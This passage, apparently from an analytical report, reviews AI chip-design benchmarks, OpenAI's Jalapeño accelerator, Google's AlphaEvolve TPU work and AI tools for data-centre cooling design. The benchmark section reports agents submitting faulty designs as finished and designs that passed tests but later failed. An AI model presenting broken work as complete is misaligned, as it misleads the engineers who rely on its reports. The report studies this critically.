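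Even with the most informative feedback, the results depended heavily on what the agents had to start from. The evaluator accepted 48 to 79 per cent of attempts to adapt a working accelerator, depending on the task, but only 26 to 40 per cent of attempts to build a full-size decoder from interfaces. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall acceptance rate, at 61.2 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest, at 48.3 per cent.

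### Accepted designs that later failed

Wang and colleagues then retested 69 accepted designs, running each on 32 token sequences from new text. In some sequences they also delayed the memory, reset the circuit after use or started with a partly filled cache. Forty-five of the designs failed at least once within the 32 steps that the original tests had required. The reference designs passed all the new tests, so it was possible to pass them.

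Most of the accepted designs were nearly right. They processed 2,123 of the 2,208 sequences exactly and failed on the other 85, or about one in 26. A company could not sell a chip that failed that often, but a short test could easily miss the fault. Only 9 of the 85 failures occurred on new text alone, while the other 76 involved a delay, a reset or a partly filled cache. The hidden tests had included all these situations, but with different data, so they too covered only a sample of what could go wrong.

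In 17 of the 85 failures, only the stored values were wrong, so a test of outputs over the same 32 steps would have missed them. An output test of 48 steps found every failure that the check on stored values had found in 32. Longer simulations can therefore make up for not checking stored values, but they need more computing and give the agent less help with the repair.

The public tests alone caught 3 of 48 deliberately planted bugs. The complete evaluator, which also includes the hidden tests, caught 43 and missed about one in ten.

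The benchmark's designers had similar trouble with their own accelerator for Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 64 layers. It passed every test of single operations and layers but failed 18 tests of the complete decoder. They revised it twice. One version fixed all the hidden-test failures but still failed a public test, and the other passed all the public tests but failed a hidden one.

### Correct designs that agents broke

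In a separate set of tasks, the agents started with a correct design and had to make it at least 5 per cent faster with at most 2 per cent more logic. Of 1,536 attempts, 569 succeeded according to quick estimates. The typical speed gain among these was 12 to 17 per cent, depending on the agent. When Wang and colleagues placed and routed these 569 designs, 495 still met the target, so the estimates were a fairly good guide.

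However, 571 attempts, or 37 per cent, ended without a correct design. In 194 of them the agent submitted a faulty design, and in the other 377 it ran out of budget while its working copy was broken. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol used all 420 tool calls and ended with a circuit that was incorrect and about 5 per cent slower than the original. A failure of this kind wastes time, but an engineer would still have the original design. Submitting a faulty design is more serious, because the agent has presented it as finished.

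Agents have the same difficulty when they also produce the layout. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) reports 396 runs in which six agents took digital and analogue circuits from specification to layout. Only 25.0 per cent of the digital designs and 35.2 per cent of the analogue ones met all the requirements. The agents often lost a working version while trying to improve it, or failed to repair a fault after diagnosing it.

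Claims about speed also need tests that the designers did not optimise for. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes Frostbite, a processor that has not been manufactured. Its developers say it does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simpler in-order processor. On the 15 test programs without AI tuning, the figure falls to 3.83. Most of the advantage remains, but the higher figure partly reflects the tuning.

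### Complete designs and layout repairs

In October 2026, Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released Build-A-Chip-Bench, which covers more of the design process than AIChipBench. An agent receives a description of the work a chip has to do and must produce a finished layout. The evaluator runs hidden functional tests, checks the wiring, timing and manufacturing rules, and scores PPA. The best agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6 per cent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. PPA counts towards the score, so 16.6 per cent is not necessarily the share of designs that worked.

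ChipAgents made the test difficult on purpose. Its chief executive told reporters that the test is harder than existing benchmarks because it covers the whole design process, according to *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, an article by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He would not say whether Nvidia is an investor or a customer. ChipAgents sells design agents, so it may benefit from a benchmark that makes general-purpose models look inadequate.

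Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, tested agents on the last problems to fix before tape-out, when a design is sent for manufacture. Their benchmark, PostEDA-Bench, contains 145 tasks. In some, a layout breaks the manufacturer's design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire. In others, it misses a target for power, performance or area. In one task, the agent must shorten a circuit's clock cycle from 212.2 picoseconds to 210.

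| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Repair rule violations that the researchers created | 85.5% |
| Repair violations that layout software left behind | 36.7% |
| Improve power, performance or area | 64.6% |
| Meet targets for two or three of these at once | 20.0% |

The trade-off tasks could all be solved, because Liu and colleagues took each target from a design they had found by trying many software settings. Several models failed because they optimised the measure that missed its target at the expense of the others. The best result came from a Qwen model combined with Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method for choosing which settings to try next. Without it, when the Qwen model chose its own actions, it succeeded on only 4 per cent of these tasks. But adding Bayesian optimisation to GPT-5 lowered its success rate from 11.5 to 5 per cent.

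These scores probably understate what agents can do now. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are well behind the best current ones. Most of the agents could take only 8 actions to repair a layout or 16 to improve power, performance and area. The longest repairs took an experienced engineer 8 edits, so the 8-action limit may have caused some of the failures.

*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the work of a layout engineer more broadly, with 353 tasks ranging from exam-style questions to complete layouts. GPT-5.5 scored 73.3 per cent at explaining why a layout had a problem, although that score comes from only 21 problems. The 11 models tested were much weaker at operating the tools through a long project. Expert instructions considerably improved the complete layouts. With these instructions, models that can read images placed macros better than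 the analytical and reinforcement-learning programs in the comparison.

### What low scores mean

An agent that scores 17 or 25 per cent may be able to do more than a sixth or a quarter of an engineer's work, because a design has to pass every check and even moderate error rates compound quickly. If an agent got each of five independent stages right 80 per cent of the time, only 33 per cent of its designs would work. AIChipBench also multiplies the success rates on its two kinds of task, so an agent that succeeded on half of each would score 25 per cent, roughly what the best two agents scored.

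Benchmark designers also replace tests that have become too easy. In January 2025, ChipAgents (2025) announced that its agent had solved 152 of the 156 problems (97.4 per cent) in VerilogEval-v2, a benchmark of short Verilog tasks. Yu and colleagues designed harder tasks because models were close to the maximum score on existing ones. The drop from 97.4 to 16.6 per cent comes from a much harder test, and agents have improved in the meantime.

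Fixed budgets also lower the scores. About 26 per cent of the main correctness attempts in AIChipBench reached a limit before the agent submitted anything. In one experiment with a small decoder, a 50 per cent larger budget raised acceptance from 39.9 to 58.7 per cent when the decoder had to stay correct for 16 steps, but made no real difference when it had to run for only one. Even with the larger budget, acceptance fell as the required number of steps grew.

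A company could also run an agent several times. If each attempt had a 26 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, four attempts would have a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one correct design. The real benefit would be smaller, because some problems are consistently harder for an agent than others. Wang and colleagues had agents repeat some tasks three times, and the results differed in 26 of 64 cases. If every problem had been equally hard for a given agent, the results would have differed in about 45 cases. The company would also have to recognise the correct design, which is difficult, as the 45 accepted designs that later failed show.

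The scores show that these agents were not reliable enough for a company to manufacture their designs without independent verification. The accelerators in AIChipBench run on FPGAs, and the same error rate would be far more expensive in a custom chip. Wang and colleagues did not give human engineers the same tasks and limits, so the results don't show how agents compare with people. The industry survey of first-silicon success suggests that people make many mistakes too.

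### Better feedback and AI-written proofs

Better feedback would probably raise success rates quickly, since feedback that located the first wrong value doubled acceptance without any change to the models. But this feedback requires a reference that gives the correct stored values as well as the correct outputs. Design Conductor used the simulator Spike in a similar way. AIChipBench also fixes how the circuit divides into modules, which makes the stored values easier to compare. An agent that invented a new architecture might store different values, and engineers would then need a new reference or a way to translate between the two sets of values. Limited budgets would also remain a problem. Of the 89 attempts that failed despite the best feedback, 43 had reached a limit, and in 39 of those the design had no fault in its stored values or the agent had already repaired it.

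Formal tools can also locate faults. For the cache that stores values twice, an engineer could specify that the number of entries increases by one only when the result is valid and the next module is ready. Proof software could then find the fault without running a full decoder. Its counterexample would need only one cycle in which the result is valid but the next module is busy. An agent could use this counterexample much as it uses a message about the first wrong stored value.

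AI systems could also write the properties and proofs, which take specialists a long time to write. A checking program can confirm every step of a proof, so engineers would not have to trust the model that wrote it, but they would still have to check the proof's assumptions. If the agent assumed that the next module is always ready, the software could prove the faulty cache correct, because the fault occurs only when that module is not ready. If one agent wrote both the RTL and the property, the same misunderstanding could also appear in both.

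The benchmarks here provide little evidence of how well agents would do this work. In the 22 formal-verification tasks in PDAgent-Bench, a model writes scripts that run an equivalence checker, which is much easier than finding the right properties to check for a new accelerator.

Even a complete proof that a circuit matches its reference would not show that the reference is good enough. Wang and colleagues built an accelerator for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that matched its integer reference in every test. But the reference rounded numbers so coarsely that it chose the same next token as the original model only 98.4 per cent of the time, below the 99 per cent they required. The most precise alternative they tried agreed 99.9 per cent of the time, but it needed 44 per cent more logic than the smallest version and ran 39 per cent slower. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy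 to give up for a smaller, faster circuit.

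## Accelerators made with AI help: OpenAI's Jalapeño and Google's TPUs

OpenAI and Google have used AI to improve parts of accelerators that their engineers were already designing, rather than asking agents to build whole accelerators. OpenAI's Jalapeño is a chip for inference (running trained models), and OpenAI says its own models helped the chip reach tape-out in nine months. Google has used AlphaEvolve to revise arithmetic circuits in its TPUs.

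### Who designed Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June with Broadcom, a chip company that also works on Google's TPUs. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Broadcom also handled silicon implementation, which broadly means turning a design into something a factory can make, and supplies the network switches. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, works on the boards and racks, and TSMC makes the chip.

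OpenAI's models worked on narrower tasks. The company's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the models explored different ways to implement parts of the design, sped up measuring and verifying each version, and optimised the arithmetic circuits. The design was finished in 2025, so the models that helped with it were older than the ones OpenAI now uses to program the chip.

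Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, described the method at an event held by Synopsys. His engineers start hundreds of agents, which work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure, change the tools' settings and try again. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analyst's article that reports Ho's remarks, describes this as automation on a massive scale, not autonomous chip design.

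Faster checking also let the engineers change the design later than usual. They used XLS, a hardware description language more abstract than Verilog, and were still making major changes on the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report of OpenAI's conference talk in August. Most chip teams try to avoid such late changes because they are expensive.

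### Nine months or sixteen

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says the project took about 16 months, counting from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). In its announcement, OpenAI gave nine months, counting from "initial design", which its engineers explained at the conference as the first RTL. Both counts end at tape-out in November 2025.

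| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | Mid-2024 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 |
| First RTL | About February 2025 (nine months before tape-out) |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Public benchmark results | August 2026 |
| Production in volume | 2027 |

Jalapeño took nine months from the first RTL to tape-out, but about a year from the architecture concept. Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for an advanced accelerator. Measured from concept, Jalapeño took a third to a half less time than that, which is still remarkable for a new team's first chip.

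In ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, Google's chief infrastructure technologist, Amin Vahdat, says the company spent two years working on the two TPUs it announced in April 2026. OpenAI also took about two years from its first hires to its announcement, but it had to build a team in that time.

OpenAI's June announcement also describes the chip as "developed from design to production in nine months", which is misleading, because tape-out comes well before production. The chips OpenAI tested in August were the first version of the silicon, A0. A revised version, B0, was already at the factory, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25 per cent more work per watt.

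As of August, OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in its computing infrastructure by the end of 2026. It expected only a limited number of systems that year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output to come towards the end of the year. OpenAI does not plan to sell the chip and will still depend on Nvidia and other suppliers for training.

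OpenAI (2025) agreed with Broadcom to install 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2029. Shan and colleagues give the next goal as 100 megawatts, a hundredth of that. A rack of 128 Jalapeños and the rack of ordinary processors that controls it together draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would supply roughly 80,000 of the chips, before allowing for cooling. OpenAI is working on a second and a third generation of the chip, which will presumably make up much of the 10 gigawatts.

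### Smaller circuits that give the same answers

OpenAI's clearest evidence that AI improved the hardware is a reduction in circuit area. With AI's help, the engineers shrank the matrix engine, which multiplies matrices, by 10 per cent and the vector units, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers, by 8 per cent. Smaller circuits leave room for more of them on the same chip.

A circuit can often be made smaller without changing its answers, because there are many ways to do the same calculation. Much like long multiplication on paper, a binary multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up*, a summary of an interview with Reiner Pope, gives the rule of thumb that multiplying a *p*-bit number by a *q*-bit number takes about *p* × *q* AND gates and the same number of full adders. A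 full adder is a small circuit that adds three bits.

Suppose a circuit has to compute *a* × *b* + *a* × *c*, where each input is a 4-bit whole number. It could multiply twice and then add the products. But since *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* = *a* × (*b* + *c*), it could also add *b* and *c* first and multiply once.

| Method | Parts needed | AND gates | Full adders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply twice, then add | Two 4-by-4-bit multipliers, one 8-bit adder | 32 | 40 |
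| Add, then multiply once | One 4-bit adder, one 4-by-5-bit multiplier | 20 | 24 |

With *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *c* = 6, the first method gives 15 + 18 = 33 and the second gives 3 × 11 = 33. The second circuit needs about 40 per cent fewer parts. The three inputs have only 4,096 possible combinations, so an engineer could check every one, or run an equivalence check for larger circuits.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that the company had a model search for further improvements to components that people had already optimised. OpenAI has not published the changes its models found. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he said human designers would have needed weeks to find them. On that account, the models mainly saved time. Saving time near a deadline can still affect the finished chip, because a team may otherwise have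 to send the design for manufacture without an improvement it could have found a month later.

The changes must have a modest effect on the area of the whole chip, although Brockman spoke of "massive area reductions". If the matrix engine and vector units together took up half of the chip, the changes would free 4 to 5 per cent of its area. Even if they filled the chip, the saving could not exceed 10 per cent, which would make room for about 11 per cent more of the same circuits.

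OpenAI also reported a 56 per cent improvement over a human design for a circuit that multiplies numbers in the 16-bit format BF16. ServeTheHome lists this among gains in power, performance and area but doesn't specify which of the three improved. Shan and colleagues report that the AI-assisted circuits were faster and used less power than the initial ones, but OpenAI did not give the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions for that comparison. The initial circuits may also have been easier to beat than the best designs engineers could have made with more time.

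### Letting AI program the chip

OpenAI's engineers expected AI to write much of Jalapeño's software, and that expectation influenced the hardware. On most accelerators, software explicitly moves data into a small, fast memory before the chip uses it. Jalapeño's cores instead have caches and try to fetch data before they need it (prefetching). Shan and colleagues explain that this design avoids some fixed delays but makes a kernel's speed harder to predict. A programmer might have to try many versions to find a fast one, and an AI agent can do that tedious work.

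OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-Astra, helped the team get three openly available models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. None were in the original production plan. One was DeepSeek R1, which uses an unusual form of attention. OpenAI had no kernels for it before preparing for the benchmark, and Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote fast ones without help from the kernel engineers. Some of Jalapeño's kernels are about 3,000 lines long.

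The AI-written code ran selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' existing versions. A mixture-of-experts block contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI stresses that the speed-up does not apply to the full model. For example, if these blocks originally took 60 per cent of the running time and became 1.5 times as fast, the whole model would run 1.25 times as fast.

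The comparison with experts needs some caution because the chip was new. Jalapeño had been in OpenAI's lab for only months, so the experts' kernels probably still had obvious room for improvement. Google's gain on a Gemini kernel was smaller, at 23 per cent, but its engineers had a mature chip family and a rule already in regular use. Still, getting good kernels early is valuable for a company introducing a new chip. At some response speeds, the work Jalapeño could do more than doubled in less than two weeks.

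Analysts disagree about how mature the software is. Shan and colleagues call it proven and expect most of the remaining difficulties to be in hardware production and operation. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* still describes it as a weak point. The August tests support TechInsights' caution because they covered only three models and short exchanges, while a live service must handle long conversations and constantly changing traffic.

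### Results against Nvidia's chips

OpenAI tested Jalapeño with InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. Processing many requests together gets more work from the hardware but makes each user wait longer. The table shows each system's highest throughput per kilowatt and, separately, its shortest time to complete a request.

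| Model | Nvidia chip | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño / Nvidia | Jalapeño's advantage | Shortest request time, Jalapeño / Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9 times | 1.03 s / 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s / 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s / 5.31 s |

OpenAI also reports advantages of 50 to 100 times, but these apply only at the fastest response speed that Nvidia's system could reach for a single user. At that speed, the Nvidia system loses almost all its throughput. On DeepSeek R1, throughput fell from 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt to 118, so these ratios are a poor guide to ordinary use.

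The figures per kilowatt use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in these tests, but OpenAI gives no measured power for Nvidia's chips, so Jalapeño's true advantage could be larger or smaller than the table suggests. Multiplying the results by the rated power shows that a single GB300 did about 20 per cent more work than a single Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and about 30 per cent more on Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño's advantage is in efficiency, which matters most to a company limited by electricity rather than by money or floor space.

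The main comparison left out multi-token prediction, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Nvidia's systems can use it to produce text faster. When OpenAI compared Jalapeño without the technique to a GB300 with it, Jalapeño's advantage on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 to about 1.5 times. Jalapeño should also improve once OpenAI adds the technique.

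Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that Jalapeño's answers on a set of mathematics problems were as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. They still attach several caveats to the results:

- OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests.
- Single exchanges of this length are much easier to optimise for than the long, many-step sessions of an agent, which put more strain on the system's memory and scheduling.
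- The tests did not include newer and larger models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, for which Nvidia and AMD have published results.
- Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer rival than the GB200 and GB300, which belong to its older Blackwell generation. Rubin uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño and was already starting to reach customers in August.

Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its first public results, even though Rubin was using multi-token prediction and Jalapeño was not. The two were almost equal in tokens per dollar. Both chips had immature software, so the order could easily change. Jalapeño's position on cost is partly due to OpenAI paying only Broadcom's margin, which is lower than the one Nvidia earns on the chips it sells.

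### How much of the gain is due to AI

Nobody has published a comparison that isolates AI's contribution to Jalapeño. The chip differs from Nvidia's in many other ways, some of which could explain most of its advantage. The next table compares the specifications of Jalapeño and the GB300. The Nvidia figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, and the memory bandwidth per chip is that of a 72-chip system divided by 72.

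| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Jalapeño's advantage per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | – |
| 4-bit calculations per second | 13.4 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion | 1.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 15.4 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 3.9 times |

On paper, Jalapeño can do about 1.8 times as many calculations per watt as the GB300, and its measured advantage at peak throughput was 1.5 to 1.7 times. An engineer could therefore have roughly predicted OpenAI's result from the specifications alone. The specifications don't show how OpenAI achieved them, but two causes have little to do with AI: Jalapeño uses a newer generation of memory, HBM4, and a newer TSMC manufacturing process than Blackwell.

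Jalapeño also benefits from specialisation. Because it does not have to train models, OpenAI could choose a lower power rating and design it to move as little data as possible. The chip has 64 groups of circuits, each with its own nearby share of the memory, and a separate network handles the most common exchanges between them. TechInsights attributes much of the chip's efficiency to such choices. OpenAI credits AI with exploring implementations and optimising circuits, but has not said that AI came up with the architecture.

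Broadcom's experience probably helped the schedule more than the chip's efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic across customers' chips, so OpenAI did not have to design every part from scratch. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging that joins such chips to their memory. OpenAI attributes the nine-month schedule to its models, Broadcom's expertise and the close work between its own hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending, practical design choices and a very capable team.

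AI may therefore have contributed most to the benchmark results through software. If the AI-written kernels made the whole GPT-OSS model 1.25 times as fast, as in the example above, Jalapeño's advantage over the GB200 would have been about 1.5 times without them, instead of 1.9. This is only an illustration, and the experts could presumably have closed some of the gap with more time.

OpenAI could measure much of this. It has the original human-designed versions of the circuits its models improved, so it could put those versions back into the design, produce a new layout and compare the power and area. It could also rerun the benchmark with the experts' kernels. The effect on the schedule is harder to isolate, because no second team built the same chip without AI. Futurum Group suggests watching whether the second-generation chip arrives faster. That would show that the nine-month schedule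 was repeatable, but not how much of the speed came from AI, because the engineers will also have more experience and a finished design to build on.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

Google's example is much smaller, and engineers can say more precisely what the AI did. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already heavily optimised this circuit. They asked AlphaEvolve to reduce its area and power without changing its function, and it found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits.

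A circuit that adds 16 products of 4-bit numbers, for example, can have unnecessary bits. Each product is at most 15 × 15 = 225, so the total is at most 3,600, which fits in 12 bits (maximum 4,095). If the designer had allowed 16 bits for the total, the top four would always be zero, and removing them would save wires and adders without changing any answer. Such bits are harder to spot in a real multiplier because their values depend on several earlier steps. Google has not published its circuit or the size of the saving.

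The change had to pass what Google DeepMind calls robust verification methods, and TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct. Because AlphaEvolve works in Verilog, the designers could read the change line by line. Google then included the change in the design of an upcoming TPU.

However, Google's synthesis software found the same improvement on its own, so the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve. The result mainly showed that an AI system could find a correct improvement in expert-written RTL early enough for designers to build on it.

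Google made a stronger claim in May 2026, when Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. Dean did not describe the circuit, but it may be a new one, since removing surplus bits hardly sounds counterintuitive. Google Cloud also tells customers that AlphaEvolve sped up TPU design by finding more efficient arithmetic circuits. None of these statements gives a figure for area, power or time saved.

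Google has not said which TPU models contain the AI-designed circuits either. Vahdat reports in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the two chips announced in April 2026 deliver up to twice the performance per watt of their predecessor. He credits specialised designs for training and inference, along with joint work on chips, networks, software and cooling. He does not mention AlphaEvolve, and a change to one arithmetic circuit could account for only a small part of that gain. Google's engineers also use AlphaChip to arrange blocks on TPUs, which makes it even harder to tell from a finished chip what any one AI system contributed.

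Google has since released more chips in the same generation. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year. That is fast, but the two newest extend a generation Google had already designed, so they are weak evidence that AI has shortened the time needed to develop a TPU from scratch.

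## Designing and cooling the building

Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so most of the other equipment in the building supplies power or removes heat. AI can help engineers design this equipment, and it can later adjust the pumps, fans and chillers while the data centre runs. The evidence for the second use is better because an operator can change a cooling setting and see the effect on the electricity meter the same day, while developers rarely build the same hall twice to compare two designs.

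### What engineers have to decide

Many of the decisions depend on how much power each rack draws. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack draws about 142 kilowatts, and the company's latest open rack specification allows up to 250, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*. The amount of heat that air or water can carry away is

heat removed per second = mass of coolant per second × specific heat × temperature rise

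If the coolant warms by 10 °C, removing 142 kilowatts of heat from one rack takes nearly 12 cubic metres of air per second, or 3.4 litres of water per second. That much air would have to pass through the front of the rack at about 10 metres per second. Engineers therefore pipe liquid to metal plates on the hottest chips and use air for the cooler parts. They then need room for pumps, pipes, heat exchangers and leak detectors, and a floor that can bear the extra weight.

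The liquid must also lose its heat outdoors. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water, and a campus with 167 megawatts of computing equipment would need roughly 250 cubic metres an hour if it relied on evaporation alone. A closed loop keeps its water, but on hot days it usually needs more electricity for fans and chillers. Smith (2026) reports in *500,000 Designs, One Physicist in the Loop* that operators tell worried neighbours a closed-loop site uses about as much water as a fast-food restaurant, and calls this claim true but incomplete.

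Electrical distribution involves a similar trade-off. Power is voltage times current, so a 250-kilowatt rack running at 50 volts needs 5,000 amperes. Nvidia's specification includes a busbar (a thick metal bar that distributes power within the rack) that can carry that much current but needs its own liquid cooling. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current. At 800 volts the rack would need only about 310 amperes, but it would also need different power supplies and stronger protection against electric shock.

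Engineers decide how much backup to install by estimating how often equipment will fail. Suppose a hall needs ten cooling units and each is broken 1 per cent of the time. With exactly ten units, the hall would be short of cooling 9.6 per cent of the time, and an eleventh would reduce that to 0.5 per cent. This assumes the units fail independently. A power cut would stop all of them at once, so data centres also have batteries that supply power until the generators start.

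Putting the racks close together shortens the network cables but concentrates the heat, weight and electrical load in one part of the hall.

### Simulating air and heat

Engineers check a layout with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the hall into small cells and calculates how air and heat move between neighbouring cells. The software repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. A hall of 40 by 20 by 5 metres contains about 1.2 million 15-centimetre cubic cells, and a detailed simulation can take hours.

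A surrogate is a neural network trained to predict the result of such a simulation. *Fast 3D Surrogate Modeling for Data Center Thermal Management* (2025) describes one that predicts the temperature throughout a hall at a resolution of 15 centimetres. Its inputs are three-dimensional maps of the equipment's power draw and the cooling units' target temperatures and fan speeds.

The researchers ran CFD simulations of many operating conditions to produce training examples. They chose the conditions by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into equal intervals and draws one value from each interval. Ten simulations, for example, would include one value from every tenth of the fan's speed range and one from every tenth of the temperature range, whereas ten purely random choices would probably leave gaps.

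The network is a Fourier neural operator, which breaks each map down into waves of different lengths, adjusts them using learned weights, and adds them back together. The longest waves span the whole hall, so a single step can capture how a hot rack affects the air at the far end. A network that combined only neighbouring cells at each step would need many steps to do this.

*Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) measured the accuracy of a related network for a large data centre. Half of its temperature predictions were within 0.18 °C of the simulated value, and most were within 2.5 °C. Each prediction took about 0.01 seconds on one Nvidia V100, a GPU from 2017. *Comparative Study of Canvas- and Coordinate-Based Geometry-Conditioned Neural Networks for Real-Time Prediction* (2026) cites another data-centre surrogate that was about 380,000 times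 as fast as conventional CFD. At that ratio, a simulation that takes an hour with CFD would take the surrogate about 0.01 seconds.

The speed-up for a whole design study is much smaller, because engineers first have to simulate the training examples. Suppose they want to compare 10,000 layouts, each simulation takes an hour, and the surrogate needs 500 training examples. Once trained, the surrogate could score all 10,000 layouts in under two minutes, and the engineers could simulate the ten best to check them. The study would take about 510 hours of simulation instead of 10,000, making it about 20 times as fast. For a study of only 500 layouts, the surrogate would save no time.

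The final check matters because the surrogate's larger errors can hide hot spots. If servers may take in air at up to 27 °C and the surrogate predicts 26 °C, an underestimate of 2.5 °C would mean the air is actually at 28.5 °C. A search for the best of 10,000 layouts also tends to pick ones that the surrogate overrates. Chip designers had a similar problem with placement, where AlphaChip's approximate score was a poor predictor of the finished circuit's timing.

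The published errors also compare the surrogate with CFD, not with a real hall, where someone may have left a floor tile open or blocked a vent with cables. One remedy is to learn from measurements. *Comparative Study of Canvas- and Coordinate-Based Geometry-Conditioned Neural Networks for Real-Time Prediction* describes work by Wei and Ooka on a network that reconstructs the airflow in a room from sensor readings and the laws of physics, without a large collection of CFD results. But this helps only once the room exists and has sensors.

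### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular building or machine that engineers update to match measurements from the real one. Companies also use the term for a detailed model of a building that does not exist yet. Such a model is useful for planning, but nobody can check its predictions until the building is running.

Nvidia's *Developing an AI Factory Digital Twin with an Agent-Assisted Workflow* (2026) shows how agents can help build a model of this kind. ("AI factory" is Nvidia's term for an AI data centre.) The work starts from Nvidia's Omniverse DSX Blueprint, a package of sample equipment models, scripts and workflows, and goes roughly as follows:

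1. Developers give the agents Nvidia's reference designs, a site plan, the project's requirements and geographic data.
2. The agents assemble an editable model of the campus in OpenUSD, an open format for three-dimensional scenes.
3. They create missing objects, such as canopies with solar panels, and revise them to match architectural references. They save these changes in separate layers, so the original equipment models stay intact.
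4. Engineering software from companies such as Cadence and Siemens simulates airflow and heat.
5. Engineers review the results and decide what the agents should change next.

The quality of the equipment models matters more than how realistic the scene looks. A picture of a pump shows whether it fits in the room, but a simulation also requires the pump's flow rate and power draw. Nvidia publishes specifications for models that include such data, along with a library of ready-made models.

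Nvidia's main example is a hall with a fixed amount of power. Suppose it has 20 megawatts for its racks. It could run 140 racks at 142 kilowatts each, or 166 racks capped at 120 kilowatts. If the cap made each rack 8 per cent slower, the 166 racks would still do about 9 per cent more work in total. But the developer would have to buy 19 per cent more racks and find space, pipes and cables for them. The second plan makes sense if power is harder to get than money. An agent that can redraw the hall for both plans saves engineers much tedious work.

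Nvidia calls its comparison of rack settings illustrative. To demonstrate a real saving, a developer would have to publish predicted temperatures and energy use before a hall opened and measured figures afterwards, ideally with figures from a similar hall that engineers had designed without the agents.

Other vendors' claims need the same kind of evidence. Smith describes Emmy, a design tool from the company PSI that can explore 500,000 data-centre designs with a physicist supervising, but adds that PSI still has to support its promise with numbers. The number of designs alone is weak evidence that the tool works well, because a program can generate half a million layouts just by varying a few dimensions.

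### How close AI is to designing a whole facility

No documented data centre appears to have been designed largely by AI. Developers publish little about how they design their sites, so one could exist without outsiders knowing. In Nvidia's example, the agents adapt reference designs that people made, and engineers judge the results.

Standard parts could make more automation possible. *Beyond Modular* (Vincent, 2026) describes how Fluidstack, Siemens, Vertiv and other companies are moving complicated work away from the construction site by selling prefabricated power and cooling systems. With these modules, unlike with custom-built halls, an AI system combining them could rely on the manufacturers' performance data, and developers who built the same module many times could compare its predicted and actual behaviour.

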